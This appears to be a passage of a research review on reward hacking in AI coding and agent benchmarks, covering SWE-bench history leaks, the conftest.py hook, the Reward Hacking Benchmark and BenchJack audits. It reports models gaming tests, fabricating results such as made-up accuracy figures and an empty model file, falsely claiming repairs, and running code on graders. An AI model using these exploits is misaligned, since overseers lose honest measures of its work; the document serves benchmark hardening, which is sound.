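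Xiaomi's developers saw similar behaviour in early experiments with MiMo. One agent, asked to fix a bug in pytest, installed a newer release of pytest and read its source code. The developers deleted leftover build files, removed the Git history after the starting commit, blocked network access and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions. They then ran a separate "hack agent" on the cleaned environments, guided by examples of known exploits. It found many routes that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. They closed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

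This stopping rule shows only that one attacker could find no more exploits, so the developers kept checking during training. For most coding tasks, a grading model looked for attempts that relied on a leaked or external answer and set their reward to zero. In the earlier example of 100 attempts at the date-library task, zeroing the five exploits would change the advantage of each from +2.38 to −0.33. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. With 25,000 attempts per batch, there could still be almost 500 confirmed cases in each, plus any that the grader missed. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of the larger model's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000 out of $2.6 million, though the grader also ranked the quality of honest solutions.

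Gui cites a post by Vals AI, an evaluation company, titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If that figure holds for the tasks in the training run, the hack agent missed many of the leaks.

### Searching for a fix that is not there

Gui's 20 tasks, on which nearly every model searched for a fix that was no longer there, came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks whose reward varied between attempts, on the reasoning that such tasks lie at the edge of what models can do. Eight models from Chinese developers tried each task three times, as did Claude Opus 4.8, which served as a baseline. They could read the code but not change it, and they had no network access. Gui sorted their searches by severity:

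| Tier | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Future mining (low) | Looks for later commits with ordinary Git commands, or tries to fetch the fix from the live project | `git log HEAD..origin/master` |
| Hidden recovery (high) | Reads Git's raw storage for commits that no pointer leads to | `git fsck --unreachable` |
| Out-of-repository scan (critical) | Searches the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests, or probes the sandbox | `find / -name bond_main.c` |

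Gui did not count a plain `git log --all`, which engineers run routinely, or a fix that the model remembered from its training data.

Both MiniMax models searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code only inspected installed packages on one, which Gui considers normal for that task because it concerned a build failure. No model searched on two of the 20 tasks, and both sound trivial. One was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a file-type label. In one attempt at a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often clone a project at the old commit, so the fix might still be there. It then tried all three tiers.

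MiMo-V2.6-Flash searched on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, even though it was trained in hardened environments. This is compatible with the 2% figure, which covers attempts that relied on an outside answer, whereas Gui counted searches for one. Hardening may leave the habit of searching largely intact, because an agent that searches without success and then repairs the bug honestly still earns its reward, and training reinforces the search along with the repair.

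Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Jain's 63% for the same model. The fix was available in Jain's runs but not in Gui's, which used a read-only planning mode, so the model may have behaved differently in the two settings.

### A configuration file that survives the reset

SWE-bench restores the official test files, which protects scores from direct edits. In CAISI's logs, five models edited test files, for instance to change expected outputs or skip failing tests. The model that did so most often, o4-mini, did it eight times. None of these edits affected a score.

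The `conftest.py` exploit bypasses the restoration, which covers only the files named in the official test patch. The agent's added file registers a hook, a function that pytest calls while preparing its report on each test, and the hook replaces the real outcome. The official tests are intact and run normally, but the scoring code receives false results.

Wang and colleagues wrote this exploit by hand, so it is not evidence that agents use it. However, CAISI found o3 trying a similar exploit. The model added a `sitecustomize.py` file, which Python runs at startup, to make the tests import a newer installed version of the library instead of the code it was meant to repair. This never worked, but o3 was also trying to influence the score through a file that does not look like a test.

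### Would a security review have found them?

The history leak is a case of information exposure, and MITRE's catalogue has an entry for exposed version-control repositories (CWE-527). Wang and colleagues class the `conftest.py` exploit as a trust boundary violation (CWE-807). Neither is a workflow flaw, because the agent receives the task, works on it, submits and gets a score in the proper order. A state-machine model of those steps would show nothing wrong, and a fuzzer that only skipped or reordered them would find nothing. A fuzzer that added files to the submission might find the `conftest.py` exploit if its oracle treated any pass without a repair as an error.

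An ordinary security review would probably have caught the `conftest.py` problem. Reviewers routinely trace the inputs to an important decision back to their origin, and here the test results come from a process that runs the agent's own code. A reviewer could object to that without knowing about `conftest.py`.

A security reviewer is less certain to catch the history leak. Reviewers know that Git keeps deleted passwords and have tools that search old commits for them, but a bug fix does not look like a password. The agent also needs the repository, and everything in it is already public. To see a problem, the reviewer would have to know that the commit containing the fix must be hidden from the agent for this task, much as a tester of the web shop has to know that payment comes before delivery. The reviewer could then check for the leak with a single command. SWE-bench's developers knew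 about the problem and had tried to hide the later commits, but they still needed someone to attack the protection, as Xiaomi's hack agent did.

### What each repair leaves open

Removing the history works only if the builder deletes the underlying objects as well as the branches and tags. The builder can check this with the same commands Gui's agents used, by listing every object in Git's storage and looking for commits later than the starting point. Deleting the whole history would be simpler, but engineers legitimately consult old commits when repairing a bug, and Xiaomi kept everything up to each task's starting commit.

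Even if the repository is perfectly pruned, a fix can still leak through build products, installed packages or the network. MIRI reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. If the builder cuts off the network altogether, every package a task might need has to be installed in advance. None of these measures removes what the model remembers from training. In one of Gui's FFmpeg runs, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had later fixed the bug, failed to download the fix, and then worked out a repair from the code.

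Restoring the official test files does not protect the other files that can influence a test run. SWE-bench could add `conftest.py` to its list, but pytest also reads settings from `pytest.ini`, `pyproject.toml` and several other files, and an exploit could use any file the list omits. A stricter rule that accepted changes only to the project's source code would reject some valid repairs. One of Gui's FFmpeg tasks, for example, requires correcting the script that configures the build.

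Scoring in a separate container stops an agent from leaving behind a background process or an altered Python installation. It does not stop the `conftest.py` exploit, because that file is part of the patch, and the fresh container has to apply the patch to test it. Even if configuration files were filtered out first, the repaired library would still run in the same process as pytest and could alter pytest's functions during the tests. Models have used this technique, known as monkey-patching, in evaluations by the research organisation METR, according to Wang and colleagues. A builder can avoid the problem for a command-line program by running it in one container and judging its output in another. This is much harder for a library, because unit tests normally import the code they check.

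None of these repairs strengthens weak tests. CAISI found five tasks that o4-mini passed with code tailored to the tests. In one, an assertion (a built-in check) failed when certain keys and values overlapped, and the model disabled the assertion instead of removing the overlap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such gaps systematically and found that 28.5% of a sample of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted an incorrect patch. The rate was 25% on 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set of training environments.

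Rajan also compared results from 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the models' success rate was about 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. Some of that difference may come from honest but incomplete repairs that better tests would have rejected, and some from tasks that were easier than rated.

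## Multi-step tool tasks: skipped steps and forged records

Unlike most repair tasks, tool-use tasks often prescribe a sequence of steps. An agent may have to clean a dataset before training a model on it, or check a customer's identity before changing a booking. If the verifier checks only for the files or database entries that the last step should produce, the agent can create those and skip the rest. This is the same flaw that allowed free delivery in the web shop example, a failure to enforce a workflow (CWE-841).

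### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark to measure how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The agent has a shell, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes, but no network connection. Its instructions do not mention evaluation or monitoring. The main tasks come in four families of six steps each:

- **Data pipeline:** clean event logs, check them, extract features, train a model, evaluate it and test its robustness.
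- **Log forensics:** find an anomaly in a service log, trace the affected requests, identify the cause and write a script that corrects it.
- **Performance optimisation:** find the slow part of a program and speed it up without changing its results.
- **Multi-file reconstruction:** find missing records, rebuild a dataset from fragments and document the repair.

In the *independent regime*, each step is a separate task. In the *chained regime*, the agent works through two to seven tasks in sequence, and later tasks depend on earlier results. In log forensics, for example, the agent identifies a time window, extracts request identifiers that must fall inside it, and then finds the data belonging to each request. The grader recomputes the earlier results, so a forged file with the right format but the wrong contents fails.

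Each run gets separate scores for correctness and exploits. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the answer to check correctness, and fixed rules search the log of commands and file accesses for exploits. A run can be both correct and exploitative, and an attempted exploit counts even if it earns no reward. The exploit rate therefore measures how often agents attempt exploits, not the share of deliberate attempts that earn reward, which is the attack success rate.

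Thaman sorts exploits into six categories. The CWE labels below are an interpretation. Several of the examples are Thaman's reconstructions of recurring patterns rather than recorded runs.

| Category | Example | Closest weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Copies the answers from a metadata file left near the logs | Information exposure (CWE-538) |
| Tampering | Edits the benchmark script to make a program look faster | Reliance on untrusted input (CWE-807) |
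| Sequence manipulation | Reports a model's accuracy without training the model | Unenforced workflow (CWE-841) |
| Proxy gaming | Submits one vague entry as the analysis of a 2.3 GB dataset, because the format check requires only one | Improper input validation (CWE-20) |
| Special-casing | Recognises the five file names in the visible tests instead of classifying documents | None; the tests are too weak |
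| Denial of evaluation | Adds delays so that the tests time out and the run drops out of the scoring | Failing open (CWE-636) |

### Sequence manipulation

Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits, more than any other category. It includes forging a marker that a step is complete, inventing an intermediate file, skipping a required check, and writing a final report without the files it is supposed to be based on.

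In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the script that checked submissions and found that the script required a report with three accuracy figures and a file called `model.pkl`, but never loaded the model. The agent made up plausible figures from the proportions of each class in the data, wrote them into the report and created an empty model file. The script accepted the submission, and only the hidden recomputation exposed the fabrication. In its reasoning, the agent described its approach as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

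The script treated the existence of a file as proof that training had happened. This resembles the medical records page that trusted a cookie called "authenticated", because in both cases the user can write the record of a completed step. Just making the script stricter, say by rejecting empty model files, would not fix that weakness, because the agent could save an untrained model instead.

Models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits in this way. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had little evidence of the other 28%.

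### Rates by model, difficulty and chain length

Thaman tested 13 models, which their developers have all since replaced with newer ones. Each step also has a hard variant, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Correct runs | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
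| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

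These rates may be too low. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but a sample that small cannot rule out exploits in about 6% of unflagged runs, which would be more than the rules caught.

Every model used exploits more often on the hard variants, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. If this pattern carries over to training, models will be most likely to take shortcuts on the very tasks that developers favour. Developers favour tasks that the model solves only sometimes, because an algorithm such as GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

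Exploits also became more common in longer chains. The rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step in every family being the first one graded on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five chains across all 13 models. A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to cheat, which would raise the rate even if its behaviour at each step stayed the same. Comparing the fifth steps with earlier ones in the independent regime would be a better test.

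### What the DeepSeek comparison shows about reinforcement learning

The 95% confidence intervals for the exploit rates of DeepSeek-V3 (0.1–2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0–18.5%) are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Because the two models share a base, the difference must come from their later training.

It need not come from reinforcement learning alone. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised examples, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 also went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, on prompts that included coding and mathematics. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained it directly from the base model for 10,400 steps, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting in mathematics, code and logic. The lack of supervised examples of a helpful assistant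 following instructions could explain some of R1-Zero's disregard for required steps. It also learned to reason at length, which may have helped it find exploits.

Thaman reports that R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families, but the rates by family do not seem to fit the sample size. The confidence intervals imply about 275 scored runs per model, or roughly 69 per family. A single exploit in a family would then give a rate of about 1.4%, yet the rates given for V3 range from 0.4% to 0.8%. The overall gap is large enough to hold despite this problem, but the agreement between families adds less support than it seems to.

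Thaman also points out that at each of the four companies, the model that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had the higher exploit rate. At Anthropic, however, that model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than Sonnet 4.5, so improved safety training could explain the difference.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide more direct evidence by measuring one model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments with known exploits. They then gave it new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Before the coding training, they had trained other copies of the model to follow a set of rules, including a ban on gaming evaluations, with reinforcement learning as the final stage. Those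 copies cheated less than the original on one set of text-based tasks, though not on repair tasks, and they still learned to cheat at coding once the environments rewarded it. What reinforcement learning rewards seems to matter a great deal, which is why environments need hardening.

### Hardening the benchmark

Thaman modelled the benchmark's standard environment on common practice, leaving checking scripts and metadata where the agent could access them. The hardening experiment applied four changes, first one at a time and then together.

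| Change | How it works | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard environment | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | File names change between runs, or later files must carry a random value from earlier ones | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results or requires evidence that the agent cannot forge | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the inputs for the current step, and cannot change them | 4.1% |
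| Hardened evaluation boundaries | The grader runs outside the sandbox, parses strictly and gives no credit after an error | 3.8% |
| All four together | | 0.8% |

Together, the changes removed 88% of exploits. If each had worked independently, about 1.3% would have remained, so they complement each other well. Step verification targets skipped steps most directly, but on its own it left two-thirds of all exploits because it does little about an answer file stored next to the logs.

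The share of correct runs barely changed after hardening, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Some of those runs may have used an exploit. Thaman does not report the share that were correct without one (honest success), but the totals put limits on it. In the standard environment, honest success was between 76.7% (if every exploiting run was correct) and 83.2% (if none was). After hardening, it was between 82.0% and 82.8%. It therefore fell by at most 1.2 percentage points and may have risen by as much as 6.1. A rise would make sense if agents that could no longer copy an answer worked it out instead, as o3 did on a log task once the metadata was gone.

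The 13 models' exploit rates average 4.6%, but the rate given for the standard environment is 6.5%, and the difference is unexplained. The reduction is still large if the lower figure is right. A more serious limitation for training is that Thaman tested finished models and did not train any in the hardened environment. The experiment therefore cannot show displacement, where a model that has lost one exploit finds another over thousands of further attempts.

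### A refund task as a state machine

In this invented example, an agent working for a shop must handle a refund in four steps: verify the customer's identity, check that the order is eligible, get the customer to confirm the amount, and pay. A state-machine model of the task has five states (Start, Identified, Eligible, Confirmed and Refunded), and each state except the last has one permitted move out.

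Four steps can occur in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and only one is correct. Each step can also be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 selections, 15 of which omit at least one step. One of these omits every step, so it also tests whether an agent earns reward for doing nothing. If the steps that remain after an omission stay in their proper order, there are 23 + 15 = 38 wrong sequences to test.

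A workflow test generates all of them from the model and treats each one the same way:

1. It resets the shop's database and opens the same customer request.
2. A script makes the tool calls in the chosen sequence, without a language model.
3. The verifier scores the result.
4. The test fails if any of the 38 wrong sequences earns reward, or if the correct one does not.

Suppose that the shop's tools accept calls in any order, so that everything depends on the verifier. Four possible verifiers would do very differently:

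| What the verifier checks | Omissions rewarded (of 15) | Wrong orders rewarded (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| The database shows the refund | 7 | 23 |
| The log contains all four steps | 0 | 23 |
| The log contains all four steps, with payment last | 0 | 5 |
| The log contains all four steps in the exact order | 0 | 0 |

The first verifier is the most natural to write, but it rewards 30 of the 38 wrong sequences. The last one passes the test but may be too strict. The shop may allow the agent to check eligibility before or after identity, as long as payment comes last. Six orders are then legitimate, and the strict verifier wrongly rejects five of them. The author can avoid this by specifying which steps must precede which others, instead of a single sequence. The test can then separate the 6 of 24 orders that should earn reward from the rest.

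In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that include refunds. They found that some task definitions left out legitimate alternatives, so comparison with the expected database penalised agents that chose one of them.

Writing these rules can be automated. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a tool that uses a language model to extract ordering rules and forbidden transitions from an agent's instructions, for example that a refund must follow verification. They compared ten extracted rules with the original instructions and found that nine were fully supported, while one left out a condition that the instructions included.

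### Steps performed only in form

The workflow test does not cover forged records or repeated steps. Its script calls the real tools, so it never forges a record. If the log is a file the agent can edit, the agent could pay the refund immediately and write the three missing entries itself. A tester could add 15 cases in which the script skips steps and forges their entries, but it would be safer for the tool server to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it. The 38 sequences also contain no repeated steps, so they would not reveal a shop that pays the same refund twice.

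It is harder to catch an agent that performs every step in the right order but defeats the purpose of the steps. It might "verify" the customer using details it looked up in the shop's own database, or check eligibility, receive a "no" and pay anyway. Adding the result of each check to the model would catch the ineligible payment, since payment would then require a "yes". Catching the false verification requires knowing where the details came from. If the agent misstates the amount and the customer confirms it, the log will show nothing wrong, and someone would have to read the conversation to find the error.

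Studies of customer-service agents suggest that final-state checks miss many procedural violations. Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, and a language-model judge found at least one violation in between 27% and 78% of their successes. Many of these were false statements to customers rather than skipped steps. Sharma and colleagues found violations in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. The most common violation was trivial, with the model writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, but o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times. These results don't show that the agents were trying to cheat, but a verifier that checks only the final state during training would reinforce a careless omission as strongly as a deliberate one.

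Rewarding intermediate steps gives an agent new ways to meet requirements without doing useful work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divide each coding task into stages with conditions that must hold at the end, and reward the agent for meeting them, using a language model to judge some of the conditions. They warn that an agent required to make repeated attempts at a fix could simply rerun the same test. They therefore penalise repeated and useless commands, and cap the stage reward at half the reward for the final result.

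Reviewers cannot always tell afterwards what an agent did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that needed an item from a ranked list of artworks. When it fetched the web page, it got only the introduction, but it claimed to have verified everything and received credit for its answer. The paper concludes that the agent skipped the check and probably made up the evidence, but finds no proof that it was exploiting a weakness in the grading.

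### Temporary repairs in Incident-Arena

Some steps look complete at first but later turn out not to have worked. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in live business software, such as a workplace chat system under simulated traffic. In each of the 20 tasks, a repair must pass two gates. The *outcome gate* measures speed and errors for three minutes after the agent stops. The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact.

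In 3,000 trials with ten models, 2,129 repairs passed the outcome gate, but 990 of those failed the safety gate. A verifier that checked only for recovery would have rewarded all 990. In 782 of all the failed trials, the repair was in place when the agent stopped but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In security terms, the safety gate closes the gap between the time of check and the time of use (CWE-367).

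It is unclear how many agents deliberately substituted a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. Fu and colleagues used four language models to judge the trials and counted this substitution as a serious exploit. In the 2,272 trials that all four judged, two models flagged no serious exploits, and the other two flagged them in 1.0% and 3.2% of trials. Most of the short-lived repairs were probably mistakes.

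The safety gate may also reject some good repairs. In 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting outside the task's permitted list. The developers confirmed that each task's reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails, but these checks don't show whether the list excludes other valid repairs.

Neither gate helps if the agent can reach the grader. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 hid code in a pickle file, forged a cookie and sent the file to the grading machine, which loaded it and ran the code. The flaw was unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), which the agent exploited instead of completing the task.

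Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could pass by reporting a repair that had not happened. They altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, its test of the database had succeeded because it happened to run just before the fault returned. The outcome gate rejected all 11 runs.

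## An audit of ten agent benchmarks against a list of known flaws

Using a catalogue of flaws to find new exploits is harder than matching known exploits to its entries. BenchJack, an auditing tool built by Wang and colleagues, is the most direct test so far of the harder task. It gives a coding agent a list of eight classes of flaw and has the agent attack a benchmark before anyone evaluates a model on it.

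The same Berkeley group had published an audit of eight benchmarks in April 2026. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that their exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

### Eight classes of flaw

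Wang and colleagues derived their classes from reported cases of reward hacking, including IQuest-Coder-V1's copied fixes and the cheating that METR observed in o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They do not link the classes to CWE, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Class | Example | Closest weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SkillsBench (coding skills) runs its tests in the agent's own container, where the agent has administrator rights and can replace the test runner | Improper isolation (CWE-653) |
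| Answers shipped with the test | The public repository of NetArena (network management) contains the answers to 5,000 questions | Information exposure (CWE-538) |
| Remote code execution | AgentBench (mixed tasks) passes some answers to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code | Eval injection (CWE-95) |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | WebArena (web browsing) pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends | Prompt injection (CWE-1427) |
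| Weak string matching | WebArena often accepts any answer that contains the right string, so an agent can list every number from 0 to 999 | Partial string comparison (CWE-187) |
| Evaluation logic gap | Terminal-Bench passes a task if all its test results are passes, which is also true when there are no results | Failing open (CWE-636) |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE (long coding projects) takes the score from a file that the agent can write | Reliance on untrusted input (CWE-807) |
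| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench component that only needs to compare database answers can control the host machine's containers | Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) |

The eight classes overlap, so any count by class is approximate. Wang and colleagues, for example, file the `conftest.py` exploit under isolation failure in one place and under trusting untrusted output in another. Eight classes is also a small number compared with the 54 categories of reward exploits in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026).

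None of the eight classes covers an unenforced workflow (CWE-841). An auditor would have to record a skipped step as an evaluation logic gap if the verifier never checked for the step, or as trusting untrusted output if the agent forged the record of it. The CWE entry is more useful to the author of a task like the refund example because it identifies the order of the steps as what needs enforcing.

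### The checklist and the three stages

Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into 30 yes-or-no checks for developers to work through before releasing a benchmark. The checks fall into seven groups: isolation, input handling, model judges, string matching, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Some take very little effort, such as running an agent that returns empty responses on every task and investigating any task that gives it a score above zero. This would have exposed FieldWorkArena, a benchmark whose validator checked only that the last message came from the assistant. For another check, a reviewer goes through each input to the scoring code and considers what would happen if the agent controlled it.

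Manual checklists do find real flaws. ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, an article about an earlier checklist, reports that an agent could overwrite the test files of SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark. But a reviewer has to repeat the work for every new benchmark and every revision. BenchJack hands it to a coding agent (Claude Code, in the published results), which works in three stages:

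1. **Mapping.** The agent finds the benchmark's official entry point, scoring functions, task files and containers. It maps the trust boundaries and lists every task.
2. **Scanning.** For each of the eight classes, the agent answers "present", "absent" or "uncertain" and cites the relevant lines of code. It records how severe each flaw is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Building an exploit.** The agent writes a script that earns the highest score it can without solving the tasks. It then checks which tasks the script failed to exploit and tries to improve it.

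The script has to run the benchmark through its official entry point with an ordinary agent harness. It may not modify the benchmark beforehand, and it may use only information and actions that a model would have during an evaluation. A stand-in program returns prepared responses in place of a real model. These rules are needed because anyone can get a perfect score by editing the scoring code on their own computer. When the script follows them, a high score confirms that a suspected flaw is real, and checking the score is much easier than judging a written argument about the code.

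### What static rules catch

In the first two stages, the coding agent can also use static analysis tools, which search code without running it. BenchJack includes more than 30 custom rules for Semgrep, which looks for patterns in code. These rules touch on all eight classes. Four other tools look for dangerous function calls, risky container settings and files shared by the agent and the verifier. None of the four covers model judges, string matching or evaluation logic.

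A call to `eval()` looks much the same in every program, so a rule can find it by searching for the name. The Terminal-Bench flaw is a use of Python's `all()` function that would be correct in most programs. To flag it, a rule would have to specify that a task with no test results should fail. Wang and colleagues say that prewritten rules poorly cover both such logic errors and prompt injection of model judges. A rule can find the line that inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt, but every model judge needs such a line to read the answer. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as a prompt that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Whether that happens depends on the model as well as the code.

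bettyguo (2026), in *BenchProbe*, relies on static rules alone. This tool checks 15 benchmarks for eight families of exploit taken from the Berkeley group's work, and never runs the benchmarks. Of its 120 verdicts, 21 were "vulnerable" and 14 were inconclusive. The check for rewritten test results found no vulnerable benchmark, not even SWE-bench, where the `conftest.py` exploit does exactly that. A broader check, for files that an agent can place where the verifier will load them, did flag SWE-bench. A pass from such a tool therefore says little about whether a benchmark is safe.

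### Exploits on all ten benchmarks

BenchJack reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark. The most common classes were leaked answers, remote code execution, evaluation logic gaps and trust in untrusted output. Remote code execution was the most severe, while prompt injection and weak string matching were the mildest.

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Isolation failures were less common but tended to affect every task. They helped enable the main exploit on four of the ten benchmarks, as did trusting untrusted output.

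The table shows how many tasks BenchJack's exploit succeeded on, first in the original benchmark and then after one round of repairs, when BenchJack could search for a new exploit.

| Benchmark | Exploited at first | Exploited after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
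| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the first exploit worked on about 90% of tasks or more. AgentBench was the exception because its exploit reached only the database tasks. There, one answer contained code that replaced the verifier's comparison function with one that always reported a match, so every later answer passed. In OSWorld, the agent similarly set the desktop's list of favourite applications to a piece of code, which the grading machine ran when it read the list.

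The WebArena total is probably too high. BenchJack's stand-in for the evaluated model answered the requests meant for the judge, and so approved its own answers. On some other tasks, a stub website supplied the content the verifier checked for. A real model would control neither the judge nor the website, so both tricks seem to break BenchJack's own rules. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 812 tasks depended on these tricks.

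The paper acknowledges that the audit does not show models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that a model might find some of them hard to construct. BenchJack could read all the scoring code, which an evaluated agent often cannot see.

### Which repairs held

A second coding agent uses the exploit and the list of flaws to repair the benchmark's code. BenchJack then attacks the repaired version. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked, but on six benchmarks BenchJack found a new exploit that succeeded on most tasks. A developer who retested only the original exploits would have missed the new ones.

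Wang and colleagues continued with the other four benchmarks for three rounds in total. WebArena and OSWorld reached 0%, and SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench fell below 10%. AgentBench started at 33%, although the paper's summary describes a drop from near 100% on all four.

The six benchmarks still open to exploits were FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, NetArena, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench. In the first three, the agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests run, so it can tamper with anything a repair relies on. The repaired Terminal-Bench marked the start and end of the genuine test output with a random code that the agent could not guess. BenchJack replaced `bash`, the program that ran the tests, so that forged results appeared between the genuine marks. The SkillsBench repair deleted suspicious programs smaller than 4 kilobytes, so BenchJack padded its fake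 programs with comments until they were larger. For FrontierSWE, the real container images were unavailable, and in the nearly empty replacements some test scripts stopped before they reached the new safeguards. This makes the 100% result for FrontierSWE less certain, although BenchJack also had a way around the safeguards when they did run.

NetArena has a closer form of the same problem because it runs the agent's code inside the verifier's process. The repair restored any verifier functions the agent had changed. It did not check the shared graph library, so BenchJack altered the library function that tests whether two graphs match.

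In SWE-bench Verified, the agent's patch has to run alongside the tests. The repair rejected patches that touched `conftest.py` and other configuration files, so BenchJack added an ordinary module to the project, along with a line to import it. The module ran as soon as the tests loaded the project, printed forged results and stopped the real tests from running.

MLE-bench failed for a different reason. Its repair moved the hidden answers out of the agent's container, but many test questions kept the row numbers of the public datasets they came from. BenchJack could use internet access, which some agents needed to reach their language models, to download the original data and look up the answers. Closing this leak would require removing everything that links the questions to the public data.

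Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the data the grader reads come from a different user, process or container than the agent's. Such separation is not enough when the answers are public, as in MLE-bench. Their comparison of the two SWE-bench variants is also weaker evidence for the conclusion than it seems. SWE-bench Pro has a read-only workspace and processes test results outside the container, and they credit this separation for its lower exploit success rate, 23% against 80% for SWE-bench Verified. But Verified contains only Python projects, whereas 465 of Pro's 731 tasks come from projects in other languages, where the new exploit did not apply. The exploit succeeded on 171 (64%) of Pro's 266 Python tasks.

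The audit did not measure false rejections, and several repairs probably cause them. OSWorld now gives zero to any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine, so an honest agent can't pass those tasks either. SWE-bench Verified rejects every patch that changes `pyproject.toml` or `setup.cfg`, even if the bug is in one of those files. MLE-bench now awards a gold medal only for a score strictly above the threshold. In one contest the threshold is a perfect score, so nobody can win gold. That contest is the only one of the 75 that BenchJack failed to exploit after the repairs, and Wang and colleagues count it as a success for the new rule. A verifier that rejected every submission would also have an attack success rate of 0%, so the repair results are hard to interpret without a test on honest solutions.

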